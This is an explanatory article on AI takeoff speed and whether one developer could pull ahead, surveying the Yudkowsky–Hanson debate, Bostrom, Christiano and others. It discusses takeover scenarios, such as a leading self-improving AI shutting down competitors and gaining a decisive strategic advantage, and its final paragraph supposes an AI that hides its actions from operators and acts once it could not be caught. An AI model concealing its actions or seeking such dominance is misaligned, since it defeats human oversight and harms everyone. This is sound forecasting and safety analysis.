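# Slow or fast AI takeoff when rival developers have unequal resources and share little

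## What takeoff speed means, and why its spread across developers is a separate question

AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. In a 2008 public debate that framed the discussion, the economist Robin Hanson expected AI to transform the world as industry did, through many inventions that build on one another, while the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky expected a burst lasting between a few hours and a few years. Forecasters still disagree about how long takeoff will last. They also disagree about whether developers (the companies, state projects and alliances that build advanced AI) will go through it more or less together or one will leave the rest behind.

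A takeoff can be fast for every developer, and one developer can pull away from its rivals gradually over several years. People often treat the speed of takeoff and its spread across developers as one disagreement because the best-known fast-takeoff scenario also has a single winner.

### Two ways to time a takeoff

The older way to measure takeoff speed is by elapsed time. In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked how long it would take to get from the first machine with human-level general intelligence to a radically superintelligent one. According to Grace's summary in *Superintelligence 6* (2014), a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. Bostrom thought a fast or moderate takeoff likely but could not exclude a slow one. He based these classes on what people could do in the time available.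 Governments could respond and engineers could test a series of gradually stronger systems over decades, but not over an afternoon.

Takeoff speed is hard to measure because, as the researcher Ajeya Cotra argues in Planned Obsolescence, both its start and its end are hard to define. AI will probably overtake people at some tasks long before others, so no single date marks its arrival at human level. Cotra proposes using progress in physical technology as a yardstick. If AI could do all the intellectual work of the scientists and engineers in fields such as batteries, robotics and industrial chemistry in 2028, the measure would be how many years of progress, at the old human pace, those fields then made in each calendar year. People who expect a fast takeoff think AI would first improve itself for some months and then produce centuries' worth of technology within months, weeks or even days.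 People who expect a slow takeoff think the same change would still take only years.

The other main measure, from the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, is based on the growth of world output. In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), he called a takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. An eight-year doubling should likewise come before the first two-year doubling. A takeoff that fails this test is fast. In *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff*, Barnett (2020) adds a third possibility, that output never doubles within a year and no takeoff happens. World output now doubles about every 25 years, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, so even the four-year doubling would mean growth about six times as fast as today's.

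History mostly fits the slow pattern. AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasting, looked for exceptions, periods when world output doubled without first having doubled over a span four times as long. It found one between 4000 and 3000 BC and probably another between 10,000 and 4000 BC. Estimates of output that far back are very rough, and nobody knows whether AI's effect on output will follow the historical pattern.

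Christiano's test is also easier to pass than it sounds. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* works through a simple case in which AI is a perfect substitute for human labour, so that world output is human output plus AI output. If AI output triples every year, world output first doubles within one year when AI output goes from equalling human output to three times as much, which takes the total from two to four times human output. Four years before that doubling began, AI output was just over one per cent of human output, so the total was barely above human output alone. With a little ordinary human growth, the total has already doubled over those four years, so the takeoff counts as slow. If AI output quadruples every year instead, the one-year doubling begins when AI output is only half of human output. Leaving human growth aside, the total has risen by only about half in the previous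 four years, so the takeoff counts as fast. The border between slow and fast is therefore near a yearly tripling of AI output.

The word "slow" has therefore caused much confusion. *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* objects that readers will take it to mean advanced AI is far off, when those who use it often mean only that progress will be smooth. For example, the forecaster Tom Davidson modelled what many people had called a slow takeoff. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, he predicted about three years between AI that can do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI that can do all of them, with significantly superhuman AI within a year after that. On Bostrom's timescale, this would be a moderate takeoff.

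The two measures can also diverge because they track different things. The slides *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?* distinguish capabilities takeoff speed, the rate at which AI itself improves, from impact takeoff speed, the rate at which its effect on the world grows. Bostrom's clock measures ability, while Christiano's doublings measure impact. Yudkowsky has used this difference to argue against Christiano's test. He says regulators can keep useful AI out of the economy for years, as they have kept self-driving cars off many roads, but may be unable to restrain the most dangerous systems. Output could then look ordinary until very late, even if ability had climbed steadily.

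People ordinarily use the terms more loosely than either measure defines them. A slow takeoff is one whose effects build up over years, and Christiano's test is the precise version of this idea. A fast takeoff happens over days, weeks or months, with little build-up.

### Speed, continuity and spread

Takeoff speed concerns the frontier, the highest level of ability that any developer has reached at a given time. Continuity, or whether the frontier moves without jumps, is a separate matter. Barnett calls a takeoff continuous if powerful AI arrives roughly when past progress would have led people to expect it. To measure departures from the trend, Barnett borrows the method of counting how many years of progress at the earlier rate would have produced the same improvement. A new system that delivers ten years' worth of progress at once is a large jump. *Takeoff*, a textbook chapter from the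 French AI safety centre CeSIA, likens continuity to a measure of surprise. Very rapid progress can be continuous if it follows a curve that people could have extended, and a takeoff that lasts many years can still include a jump that people could not have predicted from past trends.

Neither property determines how many developers keep up with the frontier. In a concentrated takeoff the gains arise mostly inside one developer, while in a distributed takeoff many developers share in them. CeSIA expects a link with speed, since the first developer to make rapid progress could pull ahead of the others, while a slower takeoff gives them time to catch up. In a 2014 comment under *Superintelligence 7* (Grace, 2014), Christiano agreed that very fast changes in ability would favour a single winner, especially if they took the world by surprise, but he saw little reason to think AI exceptional without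 such changes. Such a link makes some combinations more likely than others but doesn't rule any out, as four short scenarios show.

In a fast and concentrated takeoff, one developer's AI system learns to improve its own design. Within a few weeks it is far more capable than anything its rivals have, and no government understands what has happened in time to respond. Yudkowsky defended a similar scenario in his debate with Hanson.

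A fast takeoff could instead be distributed. Several developers with similar hardware and methods might reach human-level AI within the same few months and use it for AI research. They would all speed up together, and within months all would have systems far beyond human ability, with none more than a few weeks ahead. Hanson's forecast is somewhat similar. Barnett warns against calling it slow, because although Hanson doubts that progress will be very uneven between projects, he thinks AI could make the economy double in a matter of months.

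If the same shared progress takes a decade, the takeoff is slow and distributed. AI does a larger part of the world's work each year. The developer with the best system loses its lead within a year, and customers and suppliers keep much of the profit. Governments have time to debate these changes.

In a slow and concentrated takeoff, the build-up is just as visible, but one developer starts a year ahead and keeps that lead. It keeps its best methods secret and spends the revenue from them on more hardware. After five years, its rivals are improving faster than ever but have no prospect of matching it.

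### Lag and capability gap

Whether a leader in such a scenario is pulling away depends on how its lead is measured. The lag is the time a follower needs to reach the leader's current level. The capability gap is the difference in their abilities at a given moment. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, drew this distinction in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (2021) to correct one of his own arguments. He used the example of two identical cars that accelerate one after the other up the ramp to a motorway. If the first car entered three seconds ahead, it stays three seconds ahead, but the distance between the cars keeps growing. At an acceleration of three metres per second squared, the first car is 13.5 metres ahead when the second one starts. Ten seconds later, it is just over 100 metres ahead, more than seven times as far, although the lag is still three seconds.

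Faster progress can also shorten a follower's lag behind the leader. Suppose a leader holds 90 ideas that its follower lacks, and the follower finds 30 ideas a year, so it lags by three years. If the follower's pace rises to 300 a year and the leader still holds the same 90 ideas, the lag falls to less than four months. To keep a three-year lead while everyone speeds up tenfold, a leader needs ten times as many ideas that its rivals lack.

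A lag is easier to interpret than a capability gap, because everyone understands months and years but there is no agreed scale for AI capability. On a test scored out of a hundred, a gap may shrink only because the leader is close to full marks, and a constant ratio between two developers' scores can hide a growing absolute difference. The gap still matters more for some purposes. If a government's own developers have a new weapon, the lag is how long a rival will take to get it, but what the rival can do about the weapon in the meantime depends partly on the gap.

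A faster takeoff turns the same lag in time into a larger gap in capability, so even a short lead could matter a great deal. Bostrom's term "decisive strategic advantage" means a lead large enough to allow complete world domination. Cotra thinks a six-month lead could probably provide one if six months of AI progress produced centuries of progress in weapons. If those six months produced only a slightly better product, the leader would just gain some customers.

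### What widens a lead and what narrows it

Compute is the computing power a developer can use for experiments, training and running its models. The slides on compute-centric takeoff treat an AI system's ability as its training compute multiplied by the quality of its algorithms. Under this model, a developer with half a rival's training compute can match the rival's system only if its algorithms are twice as good. Better AI also earns money and attracts investment, which buys more compute, so an early advantage may grow.

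Developers can keep hardware to themselves more easily than knowledge. Economists call it spillover when knowledge passes from one party to another without full payment. Among AI developers, this happens through imitation, theft, staff who change employers, and published papers. The Modern War Institute at West Point counts nearly 45,000 AI papers submitted to an open preprint server in 2025, up from roughly 12,500 in 2021.

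A developer can try to stop the flow by hoarding, which means keeping an innovation for its own use. In Kokotajlo's simple model, each developer makes progress in proportion to the number of ideas it can use. A released idea becomes available to everyone, while a hoarded one stays with its finder until somebody else discovers it independently. A developer that hoards its innovations forgoes the income from selling them, which a more open competitor could earn and reinvest.

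RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026) treats what happens to an early lead as a separate question, and offers a framework for distinguishing temporary first-mover gains from self-reinforcing advantages. Compute, spillover and hoarding all affect which of these a lead becomes, but none of them is a measure of takeoff speed.

### How the questions connect

*Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* (2021), from the Modeling Transformative AI Risk (MTAIR) project, gives the most explicit map of these relations. It presents part of a large diagram in which boxes represent disputed claims and arrows represent the influence of one claim on the probability of another. One question it covers is whether AI ability will jump around the point when machines can do, or quickly learn to do, almost all the economically relevant information processing that people do. A separate question is whether there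 will be an intelligence explosion, in which AI speeds up AI progress so much that the progress curve becomes nearly vertical over a large range.

Whether there is a jump directly affects spread, because one developer will presumably reach it first, so advanced AI is unlikely to be widely distributed at the start. Whether there is an explosion affects speed. In an explosion, the economy doubles in less and less time; otherwise it moves to a faster steady growth rate, which the project estimates partly from the Agricultural and Industrial Revolutions.

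Takeoff speed affects spread across developers indirectly, by influencing whether copying a successful developer is easier than discovering improvements, whether developers keep their innovations secret, and whether leaders eliminate or absorb those behind them. Spread also depends on factors that have little to do with speed, including the fixed cost of building advanced AI, how easily AI systems can trade improvements, and the gains from adding hardware. The project treats separately the possibility that governments merge most of the world's effort into one programme.

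On balance, MTAIR expects a faster takeoff to make a distributed one less likely, though how much less is very uncertain. The effect depends on whether the ways knowledge spreads between developers, such as hiring, copying and espionage, also speed up. If they accelerate as much as AI research does, followers keep up as well as they do today, but if research accelerates and these human channels do not, a leader can keep its lead more easily.

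The project also set out how it understood the positions of the best-known participants, next to that of a sceptic:

| Position | Jump around human level? | Intelligence explosion? | Growth of the world economy | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | Yes | Yes | Ever faster, with no significant intermediate doublings | Concentrated |
| Christiano | No | Yes | Ever faster, with complete doublings of about a year on the way | Distributed |
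| Hanson | No | No | Doubles in weeks to months | Distributed |
| Sceptic | No | No | Doubles in years or longer | Distributed |

Three of the four positions expect a distributed takeoff, although their growth forecasts range from Christiano's ever shorter doublings to the sceptic's doublings of years or longer. Yudkowsky is the exception, and he is also the only one who expects a jump. The two views don't have to go together. The wiki page *Comparison of AI takeoff scenarios* adds a row for Kokotajlo, who accepts that there may be no jump and still thinks a single project could get massively ahead.

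This debate has produced three views of how takeoff will spread across developers. Yudkowsky argues that one developer's AI will jump so far ahead, through some breakthrough or by improving itself, that the rest of the world cannot catch up. Hanson and Christiano hold that progress will come from many sources and pass between rivals quickly enough to keep several of them near the frontier. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argues that a developer could turn a modest early lead into a decisive one even if the frontier never jumps.

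## The view that one developer will jump far ahead

In Yudkowsky's scenario, a company, university, hedge fund or government is working on an AI system when somebody finds a better algorithm, or runs an old one with far more compute than anyone has tried. The system becomes able to improve itself, and each improvement helps it find the next, until it is far more capable than any person or rival system. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), his fullest statement of the case, Yudkowsky is unsure whether this would take seconds, days, months or years.

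### How each gain feeds the next

The argument for this view starts from the idea that a few insights can produce most of the gain in a technology. As Astral Codex Ten retells it, the Wright brothers built the first aeroplane that could fly at all, rather than quadrupling the wingspan of one that had failed. In 2021, in written comments on Christiano's essay about takeoff speeds, Yudkowsky added the example of AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, which shocked specialists in the field. He argued that other researchers may have had many of the pieces, but only DeepMind knew how to put them together. He granted that such breakthroughs have precursors. An hour before the first nuclear pile sustained a chain reaction, there was a pile that almost did, but a near miss like that gives outsiders very little warning.

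AlphaFold 2 is awkward for his view in another way. In his 2013 scenario, an AI solves protein structure prediction after improving itself a great deal, and uses the result to build molecular machines. AlphaFold 2, a specialised program, solved the problem before any such AI existed, and no takeoff followed.

An insight alone would give its finder a single jump. *Sustained Strong Recursion* (2008), one of Yudkowsky's posts in his debate with Hanson, uses a financial example to explain why the jump might continue. A man who earns $100,000 a year buys a $10,000 bond that pays him $500 a year. If he spends the interest, his total earnings after t years barely change, from $100,000 × t to $100,500 × t. If he keeps buying more bonds with the interest, his wealth y grows in proportion to itself (dy/dt = A·y), so it grows exponentially (y = e^(At)). Yudkowsky argues that people already reinvest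 their knowledge in this way, but that they have never been able to reinvest it in the brains that produce it, as an AI could.

The same post describes chip engineers who are software running on the chips they design. If computing speed doubles after every 18 months of the engineers' own time, the first doubling takes 18 calendar months. The engineers then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes nine months and the one after that four and a half. An endless series of these doublings would take 36 months in total, though physical limits would stop it earlier. Yudkowsky considered the example quite unrealistic. He also found it not very interesting, because the engineers' minds get faster but not better.

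Bostrom's *Superintelligence* adds human researchers to the calculation. In his model, an AI's ability rises at a rate equal to the effort spent improving it divided by the difficulty of improving it further. Suppose each improvement makes the next one proportionally easier, so that human effort alone doubles the AI's ability every 18 months. Once the AI also contributes effort in proportion to its ability, the equation becomes dI/dt = (c + I)·I, where I is the AI's ability and c is the human effort. Bostrom uses the term "crossover" for the point where the AI starts to do more of the work than everyone else combined. After the crossover, the next doubling takes seven and a half months, and ability rises a thousandfold within 18 months. This result depends heavily on the assumption about difficulty. If difficulty stays constant and the AI does all the work, ability grows only at a steady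 exponential rate.

Yudkowsky expects a self-improving AI to either stall or explode. A nuclear chain reaction can also die out or grow very fast. In the first nuclear pile, which the physicist Enrico Fermi started in Chicago in 1942, each neutron led on average to 1.0006 new ones, and the reaction doubled every two minutes. It was that slow only because a small share of the neutrons emerged late. Without that delay, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second at the same ratio, and with a ratio just below one it would have died away. In *Hard takeoff* (2008), another post from the debate, Yudkowsky concludes that a self-improving AI would grow at a pace people find manageable only if its returns fell within a narrow "keyhole".

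One reader of that post objected that the growth rate in the bond equation can take any value, so the equation has no dividing line between stalling and exploding. Another noted that people will do all the early work of improving the AI, so progress will start on a human timescale. Christiano later made the related point that an AI that is mediocre at improving itself will come before one that excels at it. Yudkowsky answered that the mediocre one might come only a month earlier. None of them could settle the matter, because it depends on how quickly further improvements become harder, and nobody had measured that for AI.

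In another objection from 2008, a reader guessed that an AI's program would be short and already close to optimal, while most of the mind would consist of learned numbers that even the AI could not easily rework. Today's systems are much like this. Their developers write a fairly small training program, which sets billions of parameters. An AI can still invent a better training method, but to benefit fully it may have to train a new model, which takes compute and time. Yudkowsky's argument requires large gains from compute that the AI already has or can rent quickly, without waiting for new chip factories. If improvement depends on one large training run after another, the AI can still keep improving itself, but rivals have more time to notice.

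### Why the gains might stay in one place

Feedback doesn't explain why one developer should pull away from the others. Yudkowsky observes that countries also build on what they know, yet the country with the most knowledge doesn't keep getting further ahead. When he wrote, China's economy was growing by about 8% a year and Australia's by 3%, because China could cheaply import knowledge that other countries had already produced. Early humans and their ancestors did leave chimpanzees behind, because useful mutations could not pass from one species to the other. How widely developers share in an AI takeoff therefore depends on whether improvements move between them, as technologies move between countries, or stay with one developer, as genes stay within a species.

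Yudkowsky describes an extreme case in which one developer would jump far ahead. AI designs would differ so much that an improvement to one would be useless to another. There would be few leading developers, they would publish little, and only one would have the decisive algorithm. Progress would also speed up so sharply near the end that a seven-day lead would be enough for the leading AI to shut down its competitors. At the opposite extreme, many developers would have similar systems and sell one another their improvements, and none would get far ahead.

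Very large returns to self-improvement could produce a single winner without most of these conditions. Yudkowsky's deliberately absurd example is a simple trick that gives its finder superintelligence and molecular machines five seconds later. However open the field is, the runner-up is very unlikely to find the trick within those five seconds, and the finder has no reason to sell it. Yudkowsky expected a concentrated takeoff mainly because he thought the returns would be very large. He gave less weight to the incompatibility of AI designs, and he partly conceded that point. Open-source chess programs had improved faster because their developers shared algorithms, and Hanson had argued that AI designs would become more alike. For these reasons, Yudkowsky accepted that a distributed takeoff was "not completely unthinkable".

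Bostrom considers two reasons why a leading developer might keep its lead. Imitation normally helps followers, but a developer that falls too far behind may be unable to use the leader's discoveries because they rely on technology it lacks. Secrets may also be easier to keep when AI does the research, because rivals can hire or bribe a company's disgruntled employees, while the parts of an AI system need not have interests of their own.

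### The argument from chimpanzees

The best-known evidence for a sudden jump in ability comes from human evolution. According to Astral Codex Ten, the number of neurons grew roughly fourfold from rhesus monkeys to chimpanzees, and again from chimpanzees to humans. The first step changed little, but the second led to mathematics, nuclear bombs and spaceships. That second step took about seven million of the roughly 500 million years of animal evolution. The same share of AI's history since the mid-1950s would be about one year.

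Yudkowsky concludes from this that there may be a threshold at which a small addition makes a mind general enough to do things nothing has prepared it for, though in *Hard takeoff* he writes only that the evidence "lightly suggests" one. He is more confident that the returns to better brain design did not shrink during human evolution. Evolution did not need ten times as long for each further step towards *Homo sapiens*. The brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy, so if better mental algorithms had made extra neurons less valuable, natural selection should have favoured a smaller brain. Human brains are instead about four times the size of chimpanzees', which suggests that better algorithms made extra neurons more valuable.

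Christiano replied in his 2018 essay that natural selection had not been favouring the abilities that later gave humans their advantage. A chimpanzee gains little from being slightly better at designing tools or passing on knowledge. Chimpanzees may therefore have been a few simple changes away from much greater ability, with little selection pressure for those changes. Once our ancestors began to benefit from these skills, improvement was easy and quick. Astral Codex Ten compares this to a company that makes excellent products for years without a sales department, then sets one up and sells millions overnight. AI developers are always looking for ways to make their systems more useful, so Christiano expects them to find the simple improvements early and usefulness to rise smoothly.

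In 2021 Yudkowsky accepted that the curve would probably look somewhat different when developers aim at general ability. But natural selection favoured brains that could chip handaxes and outwit other people, and those brains turned out to be able to design nuclear power stations, an ability that had not been selected for. He argued that a small change can therefore open up many abilities at once, and that AI developers could come across such a change.

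The AI researcher Richard Ngo examined Christiano's reply in *Continuing the takeoffs debate* (2020) and found it plausible but far from fully convincing. He focused on culture, because people do most of their intellectual work by building on what others have learned. The reply holds only if simple changes could have made chimpanzees much better at accumulating culture, and if AI developers will keep pursuing every simple but powerful change to their systems. Ngo gave these two claims probabilities of 50% and 30%, respectively.

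He doubts the first claim because animals may lack much culture for a different reason. Culture may be of little use to a species until its other mental skills are nearly human. If animals copy a skill correctly 90% of the time, it passes through about ten animals on average before one gets it wrong. At 95%, it passes through about twenty. A modest improvement in memory or attention could therefore make culture much more valuable quite suddenly, even if natural selection had favoured culture all along. Ngo gave this a 40% chance of being the main explanation, against 45% for the one that best fits Christiano's reply and 15% for the possibility that culture was too complex for other species to acquire. A reader answered that some skills are easier to copy than others, so a jump for each skill need not produce a jump overall, and Ngo thought this was a good point.

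On the second claim, Ngo pointed out that researchers also overlook things. AI researchers dismissed neural networks for years after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a book about the networks' limits. Compute gets cheaper while researchers neglect an idea, and if ideas and compute multiply each other's effects, a late discovery produces a bigger jump than an early one would have. Developers also know little about what training does inside a neural network, and they may not know how to specify the ability they want.

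The AI researcher Rohin Shah defended Christiano in the comments on Ngo's post, saying that the argument is about what natural selection favoured and does not depend on how clever anyone is at optimising. If a physicist turns to abstract algebra and learns it unusually fast, her ability in algebra seems to jump, but only because she had been studying something else. Shah saw no comparable neglect in AI, because developers do select for intelligence. Ngo replied that developers could still spend long periods looking in the wrong direction. In *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*, the researcher Quintin Pope rejects the comparison between evolution and AI training more generally. He argues that in most animals, what individuals learn is lost when they die, and only genes carry information to the next generation. He therefore attributes the human jump to causes specific to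 evolution.

Human evolution shows that a modest change in the brain can produce an enormous change in abilities. But it is a single case with disputed causes, so it is weak evidence for how likely a similar jump is in AI. It is even weaker evidence that one developer would keep the benefit. Our ancestors kept theirs because genes do not pass between species, whereas anyone could read about neural networks even when most researchers ignored them. The first developer to try a neglected public idea might get a jump, but its rivals could follow once they saw the result.

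### Comparing the lag with the length of takeoff

Bostrom also has a simpler argument for a single winner, which depends mainly on timing. If a takeoff lasts hours, days or weeks, the first developer will almost certainly finish before the second begins. If it lasts many years or decades, several developers will probably go through it together. For anything in between, it could go either way. To estimate how far apart rivals are likely to be, he compared the dates at which the United States and the Soviet Union acquired six important technologies:

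| Technology | First | Second | Approximate lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | United States, 1945 | Soviet Union, 1949 | 49 months |
| Fusion bomb | United States, 1952 | Soviet Union, 1953 | 36 months |
| Satellite launch | Soviet Union, 1957 | United States, 1958 | 4 months |
| Human spaceflight | Soviet Union, 1961 | United States, 1961 | 1 month |
| Intercontinental ballistic missile | United States, 1959 | Soviet Union, 1960 | 4 months |
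| Missile with several separately aimed warheads | United States, 1970 | Soviet Union, 1975 | 60 months |

The lag for the fusion bomb matches the 1955 test of the first Soviet two-stage bomb, not the years beside it. The 1955 bomb was closer to the American design than the 1953 device was.

If these lags are a guide, only one developer would finish in almost every one-month takeoff, because five of the six lags are longer than a month and the other is about a month. For a five-year takeoff, five lags are shorter and one is about the same length. For a one-year takeoff, three are longer and three are shorter.

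Six races between two governments are a small sample, and all of them involved large physical programmes. Bostrom thought mathematical discoveries might be a closer comparison to AI. British government cryptographers knew two of the main ideas of public-key encryption from the early 1970s, and academics discovered them independently in 1976 and 1978. Bostrom thought globalisation and surveillance might shorten typical lags but probably would not eliminate them. A developer that has chosen the wrong approach may need many months to switch, even if it can see exactly what the leader is doing.

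How far a six-month lead puts one developer ahead depends on how long takeoff lasts. Suppose the leader reaches human-level AI on 1 January and its rival does so on 1 July. If takeoff lasts one month, the leader finishes by 1 February and has AI far beyond human ability for five months before the rival's takeoff starts. If takeoff lasts five years, the two takeoffs overlap for 54 of the leader's 60 months. When the leader finishes, the rival has six months left and, if ability rises evenly, has made nine tenths of the same progress.

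But ability may not rise evenly, and Bostrom argues that an accelerating takeoff can leave a rival far behind even when the two developers' takeoffs overlap. In his example, the leader is again six months ahead, and each takeoff takes nine months to reach the crossover and three more to reach strong superintelligence. The leader therefore reaches strong superintelligence three months before the rival reaches the crossover, which Bostrom thinks would give the leader a decisive strategic advantage.

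The result is different in a five-year takeoff with the same proportions. The rival reaches the crossover in month 51, so its own AI has been doing most of the work of improving itself for nine months when the leader finishes in month 60. The rival could still be far behind in ability, but only if a large part of the total gain comes in the last six months.

### Where secrecy and unequal resources matter

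A developer may find the decisive insight without secrecy or unusual wealth. Bostrom thought that a small team, or even one person, might supply the last idea, especially if most of the earlier research was public. He also accepted that the first human-level AI might need a very large programme and expensive supercomputers. In that case, unequal resources would limit who could take part before takeoff began.

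Once an AI can improve itself, its developer needs enough compute to run it and test its ideas. The developer doesn't need more compute than its rivals if most of the gains come from better algorithms that work on existing hardware. But if each round of improvement requires a large training run, a developer with twice its rivals' compute can do more rounds in the same time or make each one bigger, which helps it pull away.

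In a comment under her summary of Bostrom's chapter, Grace noted that before the crossover most of the improvement comes from the rest of the world, which suggests that the rest of the world is improving about as fast. To pull far ahead during that period, a leader would need something its rivals could not quickly get, such as a method it kept secret or much more compute.

The longer takeoff lasts, the longer a leader must keep its methods secret. If takeoff is over in a month and a rival would need six months to adopt the leader's methods, the leader could publish everything on the first day and still finish before the rival could use them. In a five-year takeoff, the leader would have to prevent copying for years or rely on an advantage that rivals couldn't erase by copying its methods.

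A small developer also has to overcome the size of everyone else's combined effort. In a guest contribution to Grace's summary, Christiano estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold increase in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. He thought such a jump was conceivable but unlikely.

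## The view that progress will spread across developers

Hanson also doubts that one team could find enough improvements to get far ahead of everyone else combined, since the whole world is already trying to improve software. Christiano expects a similar outcome for a different reason. He argues that somebody will build and sell a slightly weaker AI before anyone builds an overwhelmingly powerful one. He disagrees with many of Hanson's detailed claims about how intelligence works and thinks they distract from the better argument, so evidence against Hanson's case may not weaken Christiano's.

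### Hanson: thousands of small innovations

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) republished the posts from their 2008 exchange. In his opening post, Hanson imagined UberTool, a company whose tools all help to improve one another. UberTool keeps its main improvements to itself until its costs are so low that it can enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would persuade an investor that such a plan had even a tiny chance of working. He wrote that bursts of mutual improvement do happen but usually run out quickly, and that no more than three in human history have substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

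The nearest real case Hanson knew of was the computing pioneer Douglas Engelbart, who in 1962 proposed using computers to create a set of rapidly improving tools. In 1968 his team showed a thousand computer professionals a mouse, video conferencing, email and hypertext, the linked text later used by the web. Yet the team never gained a large lead over other developers. It lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson doubted that Engelbart would have done much better even if he could have travelled forward in time to see modern computers. Most tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and the small ones usually accumulate among a large community of builders and users.

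Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's tools did too little to help people make better tools. A better text editor saves a programmer some time, whereas an AI that improves its own design also gets better at designing. Engelbart's failure is good evidence that a head start in ideas isn't enough, but weak evidence about a developer whose AI does the research.

Hanson returned to the argument in 2014, after reading Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. He takes "intelligence" to mean average ability across many mental tasks. In his view, brains and computers do these tasks by combining many specialised parts, or modules. A system that innovates well across many fields probably needs thousands of good modules, and one that innovates far better than the rest of the world needs much better versions of most of them. Hanson thought that improving so many modules would take more innovation than a project the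 size of those that built the first nuclear weapons or rockets could produce.

Developers also don't have to make every part themselves. A team that improves a module usually sells access to it, which pays for the team's next project and lets others build on the result. Better software therefore helps people everywhere write still better software. A project gains on the rest of the world only if this feedback is much stronger inside it than outside. Hanson compared the belief in a lone winner to a mistake somebody in the year 1000 might have made on hearing that a powerful thing called industry was coming and that it involved iron and coal. That person might have imagined one blacksmith forging an industry alone and using it to subjugate everyone else. Industry actually took thousands of inventions and is spread across thousands of places.

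Muehlhauser (2016), in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*, reprinted a passage in which Hanson gives fifteen reasons to doubt that one small team will suddenly overtake the world. Several are about research, where Hanson writes that the overall design of AI systems had made only a modest difference to their performance in 60 years, that a few geniuses do not account for most progress, and that intelligence is not vastly more useful than in other work. One reader complained that the studies Hanson cites support his claims much less strongly than his flat assertions suggest, and Muehlhauser agreed.

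Some of Hanson's views now look doubtful. In 2014 he thought software might rival human abilities "in centuries". He expected computer copies of human brains to come first, but machine learning has advanced much faster than brain copying, as Astral Codex Ten points out. Yudkowsky thinks GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released in 2020, refuted Hanson's emphasis on specialised modules, because the model handled many kinds of task after a single training process.

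Hanson could answer that such a model still contains a great deal of detail, learned from text that millions of people wrote. But one developer can collect that text and train on it without buying anything from its rivals. So even if Hanson is right that intelligence depends on a great deal of detail, he may be wrong that a developer needs other developers to supply it.

He never claimed that competitors always stay close together. In one of the 2008 posts he listed conditions that affect how far the best firm gets ahead, including these:

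| Condition | Effect on the leader's margin |
|---|---|
| Competitors have unequal resources | Wider |
| Earlier wins help a firm to win again | Wider |
| Quality depends on a few crucial choices | Wider |
| The law stops firms from sharing information or parts | Wider |
| Firms need inputs from one another | Narrower |
| Firms can learn what their rivals are doing | Narrower |
| Firms share standards and design features | Narrower |
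| Many firms compete | Narrower over the runner-up, wider over the average |

The widest margin was at the origin of life, when our own form seems to have eliminated every other. The gains from farming and industry spread much more evenly, which Hanson thought was mainly because information leaked more easily by then. Yudkowsky agreed with every factor on the list, but put most weight on how earlier wins help a competitor win again and how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its next improvement. Hanson saw no reason for AIs to build up advantages faster than human teams of toolmakers do.

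Hanson later estimated that the world's transition to an AI-dominated economy would take roughly a decade, with another, even faster transition perhaps a year or two afterwards. He extrapolated the decade from earlier changes in the world's growth rate. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* accepts that there is a trend but questions what rule justifies extending it. Even if the estimate is right, it is for the world as a whole, and one developer could still go through the transition years before another.

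### Christiano: a slightly worse version first

In *Arguments about fast takeoff*, Christiano traces most of the disagreement to what happens before anyone builds very powerful AI. He argues that for most things people want to make, a slightly worse version is easier to make. If many people are trying and the worse version is almost as good, somebody will make it first. This argument doesn't depend on a theory of what intelligence is.

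In his 2018 essay on takeoff speeds, Christiano argues that before there is an incredibly intelligent AI, there will probably be a slightly less intelligent one that brings almost as much economic growth and military power. Investors would therefore want it as soon as it became possible. If a developer can raise $10 billion to train an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier it was almost certainly worthwhile for somebody to raise $5 billion for an AI that could merely transform the world, and to collect six months of enormous profits. Similarly, somebody could have spent less earlier to gain a large military advantage, and used it to seize the later developer's resources before the stronger AI was ready.

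Christiano expects AI research itself to follow this pattern. At some point, he thinks, AI will make the whole field progress twice as fast. The pace might double again in six months, and again three months after that. Progress would become extremely rapid, but people would see it coming, because AI would take over the research once it was about as good at it as humans. If human researchers need a year to double the ability of AI systems, AI will already be doing much of the research by the time it can do the same in about a year, before it can do it in ten seconds.

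Some historical evidence supports him. AI Impacts examined 38 technological trends and found ten events that clearly put a technology far ahead of its earlier path. It had looked for trends that might contain jumps, so this count overstates how common they are. Some of the jumps also mattered little. In the First World War, Germany's Paris Gun could fire a shell 40 kilometres into the air, six times the previous record, but was not a military success.

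The forecaster Nuño Sempere tried to estimate how often large jumps occur, without selecting for cases that had them, and arrived at 24%. Rohin Shah thought the chance should be much lower for AI, perhaps 5%. He reasoned that the field was already about 60 years old, so researchers might have found the easy improvements, and that a jump close to human level is a more specific prediction than a jump at some point. On either estimate, large jumps are uncommon but not rare enough to ignore.

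### Whether investors will fill in the steps

In September 2021, Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) went through the essay in writing and then debated it. Yudkowsky mainly objected that a system with 95% of the ingredients may have far less than 95% of the effect. He argued that no company had 95% of Jeff Bezos's ideas and a tenth of Amazon's market value, and that no cryptocurrency came out a year before Bitcoin with nearly all of the same ideas and a tenth of the transactions. He thought AI could also meet thresholds in the outside world. For example, an AI that could hide 95% of what it was doing would wait, because its operators might still catch it, while one that could hide everything would act.

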